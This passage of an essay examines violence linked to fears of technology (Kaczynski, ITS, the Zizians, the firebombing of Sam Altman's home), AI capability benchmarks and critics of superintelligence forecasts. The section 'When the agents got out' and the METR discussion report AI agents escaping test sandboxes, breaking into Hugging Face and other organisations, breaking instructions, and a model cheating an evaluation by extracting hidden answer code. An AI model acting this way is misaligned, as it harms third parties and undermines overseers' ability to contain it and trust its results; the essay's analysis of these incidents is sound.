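Theodore Kaczynski taught mathematics at Berkeley before he moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995, his bombs killed three people and injured 23. His victims included the owner of a computer shop, a geneticist and the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter, but also a timber lobbyist and passengers on an airliner.

The Washington Post printed Ted Kaczynski's manifesto in September 1995, after he promised to stop the killings if a newspaper published it. In one passage he asked what would follow if computer scientists built machines that could do everything better than people. He expected that either people would let the machines make all the important decisions, or a small elite would control the machines and have everyone else at its mercy. He thought people would drift into depending on the machines until they could not switch them off,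 without ever intending to hand over power.

Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in a 1999 book. Bill Joy read it there and reproduced it in his *Wired* article the next year. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, and thought he might easily have been a target himself. He still did not think this refuted Kaczynski's argument, and he was right, since a murderer can make a valid argument.

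It is less clear how far Kaczynski's argument explains his murders. Intelligent machines take up only a few paragraphs of his 35,000-word manifesto, whose main complaint is that industrial society has already taken away people's control over their lives. Prosecutors also found a 1971 journal entry in which he called his motive "simply personal revenge" and said he did not expect to accomplish anything. A psychiatrist who examined him for the court provisionally diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia, a diagnosis Kaczynski rejected. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

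Kaczynski had admirers in Mexico. In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two academics at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. A group called Individuals Tending toward the Wild (ITS, after its Spanish name) claimed responsibility. Leigh Phillips reported in *Nature* in 2012 that the group opposed nanotechnology and warned of grey goo, or runaway self-copying machines.

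Drexler himself had backed away from grey goo seven years before the bombing. ITS took the most extravagant claims about nanotechnology more seriously than nearly all nanotechnologists did. Nordmann complained that opponents who accept a far-fetched future make it more credible. The bombing shows that their belief in it can also lead them to violence, which is much worse.

Yet ITS did not rely on the fear of grey goo to justify its attacks for long. It gave up Kaczynski's hope of overthrowing industrial society and began to claim attacks on people who had no connection with nanotechnology. In 2017 it claimed the killing of a young woman at Mexico's national university, but a court later convicted her boyfriend. The group's statements are therefore doubtful evidence of what it did, and even more doubtful evidence of its motives.

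### The Zizians

The people known as Zizians have a closer connection with AI. Jack "Ziz" LaSota, a programmer and blogger, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area around 2016, hoping to help make AI safe. She joined the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings, but later fell out with them. In 2019 police arrested her and three others during a protest at a rationalist retreat.

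*A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, an Associated Press report that WTOP News carried in June 2026, links the group to six deaths. It describes the members as young computer scientists who seem to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. CBS News says they met online through shared anarchist beliefs. LaSota rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

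Two of the six dead belonged to the group, and people outside it shot them. The first died in November 2022, when tenants attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, in Vallejo, California, and he shot at them. Courthouse News' *Judge confirms trial date for ‘Zizian cult' murder case* (2025) reports that Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao face trial for the attempted murder of Lind and for their friend's death. Lind was killed in January 2025, before he could testify, and prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with his murder.

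Richard and Rita Zajko were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania on New Year's Eve 2022. Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder in June 2026. She has denied killing them and has suggested in court filings that her father may have shot her mother and then himself. PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026) reports that the district attorney admitted having no "smoking gun" but described many smaller pieces of evidence, including shell casings that matched a gun someone had fired at Michelle's home in Vermont.

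The last two deaths came in January 2025, when Border Patrol agents stopped a car in Vermont. Prosecutors say the driver, Teresa Youngblut, shot the agent David Maland without warning. Other agents killed the passenger, Felix Bauckholt. Agents had said they were checking Bauckholt's visa, but in a motion quoted in NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), the defence says they already knew the visa was valid and had decided to detain the pair on suspicion of smuggling people.

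The courts have moved slowly. In February 2026 seven people linked to the group were in jail in three states and none had gone on trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. Later reports have been of hearings and new charges. The Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026) reported that defendants had disrupted a murder case in California. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, describes a hearing that September, the first in over a year. The judge complained about delays in sharing evidence and set another hearing for 23 November.

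Nobody has charged LaSota over any of the deaths. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge in Maryland of possessing guns while a fugitive (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). On 12 November she told the court that she wanted to represent herself, and Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would. Maryland had also charged LaSota, Zajko and their associate Daniel Blank with trespassing, gun and drug offences. The state cases against LaSota and Blank have since stopped, hers in August, according to Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, a hostile account in a partisan outlet.

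The choice of victims had little to do with AI. Lind was trying to evict tenants over unpaid rent. Zajko had quarrelled with her parents about how she lived, and her mother had texted an apology a few hours before the shooting. Maland had stopped a car. None of the victims worked on AI, and prosecutors have not alleged that anyone attacked them to hasten or prevent superhuman AI.

Worry about AI helped bring some of the group together, as it has thousands of people who never hurt anyone. Former acquaintances consider another idea more important. LaSota developed it from the rationalists' discussions of decision theory, and it holds that one should never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences of resisting. People who accepted this might fight an eviction far harder than the rent at stake would justify. This could explain the attack on Lind better than any forecast about AI, though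 nobody has shown in court that it does.

### Attacks on AI companies

In November 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices because a man once connected with the protest group Stop AI had apparently talked about hurting them. Stop AI said the man had assaulted one of its members, and that it had warned the police and the AI companies about him.

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco while he was at home, but nobody was hurt. About an hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down and kill the people in it. Tech Digest's *Man charged with attempted murder after attack on OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) lists state charges including arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security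 guard, as well as a federal explosives charge. Prosecutors say he was carrying an anti-AI manifesto.

In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel on his behalf. In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details of his mental health emerged in court, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

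Two days after the firebomb, someone in a passing car appeared to shoot at the same house. Police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun. Thubron gives no motive in *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire*, so this incident should not count as violence over AI.

If the prosecutors are right about Moreno-Gama, beliefs about AI explain his choice of target much better than they explain the choice of targets in the Zizian cases. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes an essay he published earlier that year, in which he predicts that AI will wipe out humanity. But he also expresses admiration there for a "warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas, and that admiration doesn't follow from any forecast about AI. Altman himself warned of the same danger in 2015 and responded by helping to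 found OpenAI.

Groups that campaign against AI condemned the attack. PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, said violence against anyone went against everything it stood for. Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years, but had no other involvement with the group. When he wrote that it was "time to actually act", a moderator warned him that the group would ban anyone who called for violence. Stop AI said it did not condone any violence, according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*.

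PauseAI and Altman drew different lessons from the attack. PauseAI argued that worried people without a peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone. In a statement that appears in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman breaks silence, shares rare family photo after Molotov cocktail*, Altman mentioned a recent "incendiary" article about him, said he had underestimated the power of words, and called for calmer rhetoric. Both have an interest in their explanation, since PauseAI offers such an outlet and the rhetoric is about Altman, and one attack is not enough evidence to tell which of them is right.

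A person can believe predictions of extinction and still reject violence as both wrong and useless. Some critics think such predictions lead logically to violence, because an attack on a company that is about to kill everybody looks like self-defence. But self-defence has to stop the danger. Burning an executive's house would leave his company's computers running and his rivals at work, and it would make governments less willing to listen to people who share the attacker's fears. Yudkowsky has condemned private violence, although in *Time* in 2023 he wanted governments to enforce an international ban on large AI training runs, if necessary by bombing a data centre.

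### Does the belief predict the violence?

We can't calculate a rate of violence from these cases, because they became well known for being violent, and nobody keeps a list of the believers who never were. Any rate would also depend on who counts as a believer. Suppose that a million people fear AI, that 10,000 of them have built their lives around that fear, and that five of those 10,000 commit attacks in ten years. The rate would be one in 200,000 among everyone who shares the fear, but one in 2,000 among those who have built their lives around it. Either rate would be hard to interpret without the rate among people of the same age and sex who never think about AI.

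Research on radicalisation suggests that extreme opinions are a poor guide to who will become violent. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argued in 2017 that radical opinions and radical actions need separate explanations. The great majority of people with extreme opinions never act on them, while some people who care little about the cause join violent groups because a friend or brother already belongs or because they want excitement.

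Comparing violent extremists with non-violent ones is more informative. The criminologist Gary LaFree and colleagues did this in 2018 with records of nearly 1,500 radicalised people in the United States. Those with radical friends, a criminal record, a history of mental illness or no steady job were more likely to have used violence. The records came from public sources such as news reports, and journalists look harder into the past of someone who has killed, so the study may exaggerate the role of mental illness. It covered the far right, the far left and Islamists, and included little about people who fear machines.

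Isolation seems to make violence more likely, but it is also partly a result of violence. The sociologist Donatella della Porta found that left-wing militants in Italy and Germany who went underground lost touch with everyone who might have disagreed with them. Aum's most committed members lived in closed communes, and LaSota and her friends were living in trucks when the police found them. But people hiding from the police have to live apart, so finding them isolated does not show that isolation made them dangerous.

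A deadline can make violence more tempting, because slower methods no longer seem worth trying. But most deadlines pass peacefully. In October 1844 tens of thousands of Americans who followed the preacher William Miller waited for Christ to return, and when he didn't, some drifted away and others founded new churches. Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion, argues in *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000) that an apocalyptic group is most dangerous when it thinks its mission is failing, whether because of its own weakness or its enemies. Aum fit this description after its election defeat and again when it expected the raid. Her account also complicates the criticism of the Japanese police, since a raid can set off the violence it is meant to prevent.

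A leader's authority matters because someone has to decide what a belief requires. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed former members of Aum for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999) and described followers who had surrendered their judgment to Asahara. When Asahara decided that the prophecy required killing, they had nobody else to consult. People who fear superhuman AI have well-known writers but no commander, and Moreno-Gama allegedly ignored the rules of the group whose server he used. The lack of a commander makes an organised campaign like Aum's less likely, but it also leaves the movement unable to restrain a person acting alone.

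The content of a belief still matters in some ways. It can determine the target, as it apparently did when ITS attacked nanotechnologists. Beliefs about what is permitted probably matter more for violence than forecasts do. Asahara's teaching that murder could benefit the victim is a much worse sign than his prediction of a world war, which many peaceful people also expected in the 1980s.

People planning violence also tend to tell someone. In a 2014 study of 119 lone terrorists, Paul Gill and colleagues found that about 64 per cent had told family or friends that they intended to commit terrorism. The study left out people who said something similar and then did nothing, so it doesn't show how often such remarks lead to attacks. Four months before the firebomb, PauseAI's moderator had one ambiguous message to judge by.

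## What changes if superhuman AI turns out to be feasible?

Critics struggled to decide whether to answer the believers in superhuman AI, partly because such machines seemed so unlikely. In 2000 Weizenbaum thought they were many generations away, if anyone could build them at all, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could write a program that could design its own successor. Weizenbaum's forecast cannot have failed yet, since only about one generation has passed. But anyone who repeats either man's doubts today must account for AI results that would have astonished most sceptics in 2000.

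### What the machines can do

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time t that a person needs, which has roughly this form:

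P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b says how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it, since models usually finish much sooner than people do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results:

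| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of about 16 hours or more. In METR's new results that November, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, citing The Information.

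ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a program can work out the rules and goals of small, unfamiliar games by playing them without instructions. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. By the foundation's count, Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent in September. Astra scored 99.9 per cent when it ran inside software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had reached general intelligence.

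The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version. The test's makers had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the early failures may have been due to errors in the test.

A much larger claim followed in November. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his weekly newsletter (*AI #196*) that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He added that Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A newsletter is weak evidence for a claim this large, and even after a computer has checked a proof, mathematicians must confirm that it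 proves the right statement.

Lanier questioned how anyone would write the first clever program. Engineers have largely avoided that problem by writing programs that train a model on enormous amounts of human work and practice, and much of what the model can do comes from this training. Kurzweil's answer to Lanier has held up better than Lanier's objection, but Kurzweil expected programmers to succeed by copying the brain's methods, and today's language models did not require a detailed copy of a brain.

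### What the tests leave out

Long time horizons are hard to measure. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a wide confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit. METR warned in May that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

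Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar. On METR's curve, if b is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of 4 hours or less. Few employers would keep a programmer whose work failed half the time, though a program can try again if a failed attempt does little harm and somebody can tell that it failed.

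Outside the tests, a computer often can't check whether work has been done well. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed too few people, drawn too heavily from its staff's peers. A computer can score every METR task, so the tests leave out work that calls for judgment about what is worth doing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers and developers can therefore train models on them.

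METR tried to fill this gap in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

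Results from real workplaces are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing some kinds of code.

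In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such figures refute the famous charts. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that forecasts based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times too high. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task. Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes a newcomer a forty-hour week would then take a specialist half a day, which is close to the length of task on which agents at OpenAI succeed about half the time. This can't account for all of the gap Naam finds at 80 per cent, so his main point, that agents are far less dependable in a real office than in a test, still holds.

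Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports an even harsher result. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave agents long, realistic tasks in 11 fields, such as searching thousands of files for what a financial analyst needs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters that refuse some requests lowered the scores in biology and computer security, but they can hardly explain the zeros in law.

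### Are machines now improving machines?

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that help design better machines. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 looking for signs of this.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR gave the polls very little weight. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that people still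 ran the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

There are several reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate. METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from every developer. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help others go faster. He may be right, but outsiders now have to trust METR's estimate.

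Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report to mean that machines could be fully improving themselves within a year. He is extrapolating a long way from a company whose researchers still make the most important contributions. An earlier experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, gives a better idea of what agents could do alone. Six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved 33-fold. Each could spend up to $10,000, and the two best achieved further gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. Newer models may do better, but in mid-2026 none of the six could replace the volunteers.

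### How likely is it now?

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its expert panel's forecasts of when artificial general intelligence would exist. It defined this as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is close to superhuman AI. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that it did, the median year for its arrival was 2050, or 2047 among forecasters with an outstanding record.

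People who quote the 2050 date often leave out both the definition and the assumption. Someone who held both median views would put the chance by 2050 at about 40 per cent, which is half of 80. The institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that the experts substantially underestimate progress. OpenAI, which has an interest in sounding confident, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

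Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's methods, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, the magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. If he is right, the current boom could end well short of superhuman AI. But LeCun objects to one method, whereas Weizenbaum thought no method would work for generations. Researchers who agree with LeCun are looking for another method.

Plans that assume a negligible chance of superhuman AI have become hard to defend. AI's success on tests doesn't prove that anyone will build a machine that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, and a careful person could still think this probably won't happen before 2050.

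### When the agents got out

AI agents did harm in 2026 without being superhuman. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems when they escaped the test, which was meant to be isolated, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigators reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

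More incidents followed at OpenAI, including one that September in which an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. Misconfiguration isn't the only reason agents break rules. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one of their instructions in 196 of 200 computer security trials in SemiAnalysis's November tests.

The break-ins combine harm from pursuit with harm from success. Engineers made mistakes in tests they ran because their companies were trying to build more capable machines. But the agents did damage only because they were good at breaking into computers, and the same mistakes with 2022 models would probably have been harmless. This kind of harm can occur even if the advocates' vision of superhuman AI comes only partly true.

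It also complicates Lanier's view that talk of autonomous machines mainly lets people avoid responsibility. The companies responsible for the Hugging Face attack were easy to name, as he would insist. But nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a critic who looked only for someone who intended the harm would have missed how it happened.

None of this shows that a superhuman AI would kill everyone. The companies discovered the escape and stopped it, and they might not be able to do that with a machine that could outwit them. Still, investigators can now read the logs of an actual escape, whereas Joy and Yudkowsky had to rely on thought experiments.

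### Horgan stops laughing

John Horgan, the science journalist who interviewed Minsky in 1993, appeared as the token sceptic at the Singularity Summit in San Jose in 2008. He reminded the audience that science had made little progress against cancer and schizophrenia, and told them he had once become a godlike cosmic computer on a drug trip and hadn't enjoyed it. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls thinking of the believers as a harmless cult for technical people.

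He now takes the advocates of superhuman AI seriously because of ChatGPT and Donald Trump. ChatGPT surprised him, and although he expects the AI bubble to burst as the dot-com bubble did, he thinks the programs will go on changing society, as the internet has. Some of the world's richest men have also adopted versions of the singularity idea and grown close to Trump, who has promoted investment in AI and cut its regulation.

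Horgan stands by a 2008 article of his that called the singularity a pseudoscientific fantasy, and he points out that cancer and mental illness remain unsolved. But he has changed his mind about what its believers could do to other people, the question Weizenbaum had always wanted critics to ask. He wrote in October 2025, so the results from 2026 cannot have persuaded him.

### Becker and his critics

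Horgan recommends *More Everything Forever* (2025) by the astrophysicist and science writer Adam Becker, who argues that the billionaires' vision of superintelligence, immortality and life in space is implausible and dangerous. Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* summarises one of his technical arguments. When Becker asked ChatGPT whether the Great Wall of China was the only artificial structure visible from Spain, it replied that people there could also see the Eiffel Tower and the skyscrapers of Dubai. He thinks such errors will continue until an AI truly understands how words relate to things, and that more training data may make matters worse.

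The political scientist Henry Farrell admires the book's account of AI as a myth. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) compares the believers to the alchemists who won the support of Emperor Rudolf II in Prague. But he allows that the vision may have led to real discoveries, much as Max Weber thought the fear of damnation had driven Calvinists to work and save.

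Farrell also links belief in superhuman AI to a major government decision, which earlier critics of transhumanism had struggled to do. He writes that prominent people in the Biden administration expected machines to start improving themselves soon, and that this was the main reason the United States denied China the most advanced chips. They hoped that a lead of a couple of years would become a lasting advantage. If he is right, this belief shaped relations between two nuclear powers. But outsiders can't easily check how much it mattered, because Farrell learned this in off-the-record conversations and the administration's public case relied heavily on China's military.

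In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, the futurist David Wood (2025) thinks Becker's technical case is badly out of date. According to Wood, Becker assumes that engineers would have to understand the brain and copy it in minute detail, but they have since trained capable neural networks without doing either. Wood also thinks it misses the point to show that exponential trends such as Moore's law end, because a trend can slow down and still produce machines that help design their successors.

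Wood is right that an argument against copying the brain counts against mind uploading and Kurzweil's old forecast, but not against the systems that companies are building. The false answer about Spain also proves little, since it shows only one program's mistake at one time. However, Wood is too quick to answer most questions about further progress with a confident yes. New chips and designs are possible, but he doesn't show that they will be enough.

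He also objects that Becker uses people's other errors against them. Bostrom has said shocking things about race, and Musk is naive about living on Mars, but neither fact is evidence about whether AI could escape human control. Scott Alexander found the same mistake in O'Neil.

### Four more positions from 2025

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further than Becker in *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term for different products, and describe language models as machines that extrude plausible text without understanding it. They think predictions of paradise and of doom both advertise the product, and they recommend ridicule as one way to resist. Ridicule is an easy response to a chatbot that a company has oversold. It works less well against an agent that has broken into somebody's servers, because the harm is the same whether or not the program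 understood what it was doing.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argue instead that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything over decades. Companies have to reorganise work around an invention, regulators have to approve it, and people have to learn to trust it, so even rapid progress in laboratories spreads slowly. This position is compatible with a high score on almost any benchmark. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised by the models' weakness at open-ended tasks. But slow adoption in hospitals or law firms would offer little protection if the important changes happened inside the laboratories, where adoption is very fast.

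In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI without being able to specify its goals. They conclude that a superhuman AI would pursue goals nobody chose, and that people would die because they were in its way. They call for an international ban.

The computer scientist Cal Newport was astonished that Yudkowsky, in an interview about the book, never explained how anyone would build a superintelligence. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport imagines a speaker telling a bioethics conference how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would want to know why he expected anyone to clone one. Newport thinks believers spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived, then began asking after ChatGPT's release what would happen *when* it did. Nordmann had criticized the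 same shift from "if" to "then" in 2007.

A safety researcher who is himself sceptical of language models replied in the comments that a talk about fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the doubters among them said it would take 15 years, not five. This reply is better than Newport's analogy because it makes the need for the talk depend on the odds and the effort under way, as Nordmann's critics had proposed. Newport had also supported his doubts by saying that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations, a claim that was already hard to maintain a year later.

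### From "impossible" to "harmless"

Let p be the probability that a technology works, S the harm it would do if it worked, and U the harm people do while pursuing it. Then:

expected harm = U + p × S

A critic who was sure that p was practically zero could ignore S, however terrible the stories about it, but could not conclude that U was zero as well. When p rises, the second term grows and the first remains, so better machines are no reason to withdraw a complaint about how believers treat other people today. A rise in p also makes the promised benefits more likely, and a full account would have to weigh them against the harm.

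Suppose the chemist who found the diabetes herb inert repeats her test and finds that it does lower blood sugar, sometimes by a lethal amount. Patients who take it face a danger she had ruled out. A patient who threw away her insulin for the herb before anyone had tested it was still just as reckless.

The formula is slightly too simple, because some of the harm from pursuit depends on p. For example, the money spent is wasted if the machine can't be built. The Biden administration's chip controls may have been prudent if self-improving AI was a few years away, or an expensive mistake if it wasn't. Becker quotes Sam Altman as saying that a powerful superintelligence would make climate change fairly easy to deal with. The more likely such a machine is, the less foolish that hope becomes, but carbon dioxide keeps accumulating in the meantime.

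Other harms hardly change. The Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text to train OpenAI's safety filter suffered whether or not the company succeeds. The same goes for a translator who is paid nothing when her work is used to train a system, and a borrower who is refused by a program and can't get anyone to tell her why. Building a superhuman machine would not give programmers the right to decide who should own it. If anything, the worry about who controls the machine grows with p, because control is worth much more if the machine works.

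Critics who dismiss advocates of superhuman AI solely because the technology can't work weaken their own warning, since readers will have a reason to stop listening to them as soon as a machine does something impressive. Weizenbaum foresaw this when he called debates about feasibility a losing game. Critics such as Gebru and Torres are in a stronger position because the harms they list would occur with or without superhuman AI.

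Critics still have reason to dispute feasibility. If a promise is false, saying so may save investors' money and deprive promoters of authority, as the attack on Fisher's 17 per cent figure deprived British eugenicists of their favourite argument. Naam shows how to do this safely by giving a number, a date and a method, so that readers can use next year's figures to correct him without discrediting everything else he has written.

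Becker argued both that the billionaires' vision is infeasible and that it would be undesirable if it came true. But he tied the two arguments so closely that the first, which is weaker, damages the second. Wood gives "three cheers" to Becker's warning that men like Musk and Altman would do great harm with more power, but still calls the book dangerous because Becker tells readers not to worry about the machines.

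## How can one decide whom to take seriously, and how to respond?

A critic who accepts that believers can do harm before their machine works still can't investigate all of them. To choose between them, she needs to add their capacity to act to the last section's formula. As an illustration only:

expected harm = a(pD + C)

Here p is the chance that the technology works, and D is the harm if it does. C is the harm the adherents would do by pursuing it at full capacity, and a is their actual capacity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

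Suppose two groups believe in the same machine, with p = 0.01, D = 1,000 and C = 20, so the bracket equals 30. A club with a newsletter might have a = 0.001 and score 0.03. A group that runs large companies and advises ministers might have a = 0.5 and score 15, which is 500 times as much, even though both groups hold the same beliefs.

Suppose a physicist proves that the machine is impossible, so p = 0. The powerful group still scores 10. A critic who then dismisses the group is also treating C as zero, probably without noticing.

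Her own attention can also raise a. In September 1921 the *New York World* ran a long exposé of the Ku Klux Klan, and Congress held hearings. The Klan's leader later called this the best advertising it ever got, and membership grew rapidly over the next few years. The Klan had already hired publicists and paid recruiters on commission, so the exposé doesn't explain all of this growth, but it probably contributed.

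Suppose an exposé adds 0.001 to a group's capacity but shames it into behaving better, so that C falls from 20 to 18. The club's score nearly doubles, from 0.03 to 0.056, while the powerful group's score falls from 15 to about 14. Vinsel's worry about criti-hype therefore matters more for obscure groups than for famous ones.

All these numbers are guesses, and a critic who dislikes a group can choose them to condemn it. A single number for capacity is also crude, since a group may be good at lobbying but not know how to build the machine, or a rival may build it first. Capacity can change quickly, as DeepMind's did in the four years before Google bought it, so a low score is a reason to check again in a year or two.

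### The mugger's arithmetic

The size of D causes a worse problem, because by this arithmetic whoever describes the biggest catastrophe gets the most attention. Suppose the club announces that its machine might destroy everyone who could ever live, and puts D at a billion. Even if the critic cuts p to 1 in 10,000, the club now scores about 100.

Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky gave it in 2007. Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that he would keep such a promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what the wallet contains. Pascal sensibly answers that he finds this much harder to believe than a promise of 100 livres.

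The mugger then claims magic powers that can produce any number of happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and would use them to keep any promise he makes. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, against a loss of one, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal may have gone wrong by giving every promise the same probability, after rightly saying that bigger promises are less believable. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. But it's hard to show that a reasonable person's probabilities must always fall that fast.

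*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the conversation to a pub and removes the magic. This mugger wants a pint, and he argues from plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it. His reasoning resembles the calculation about future lives that O'Neil attacked.

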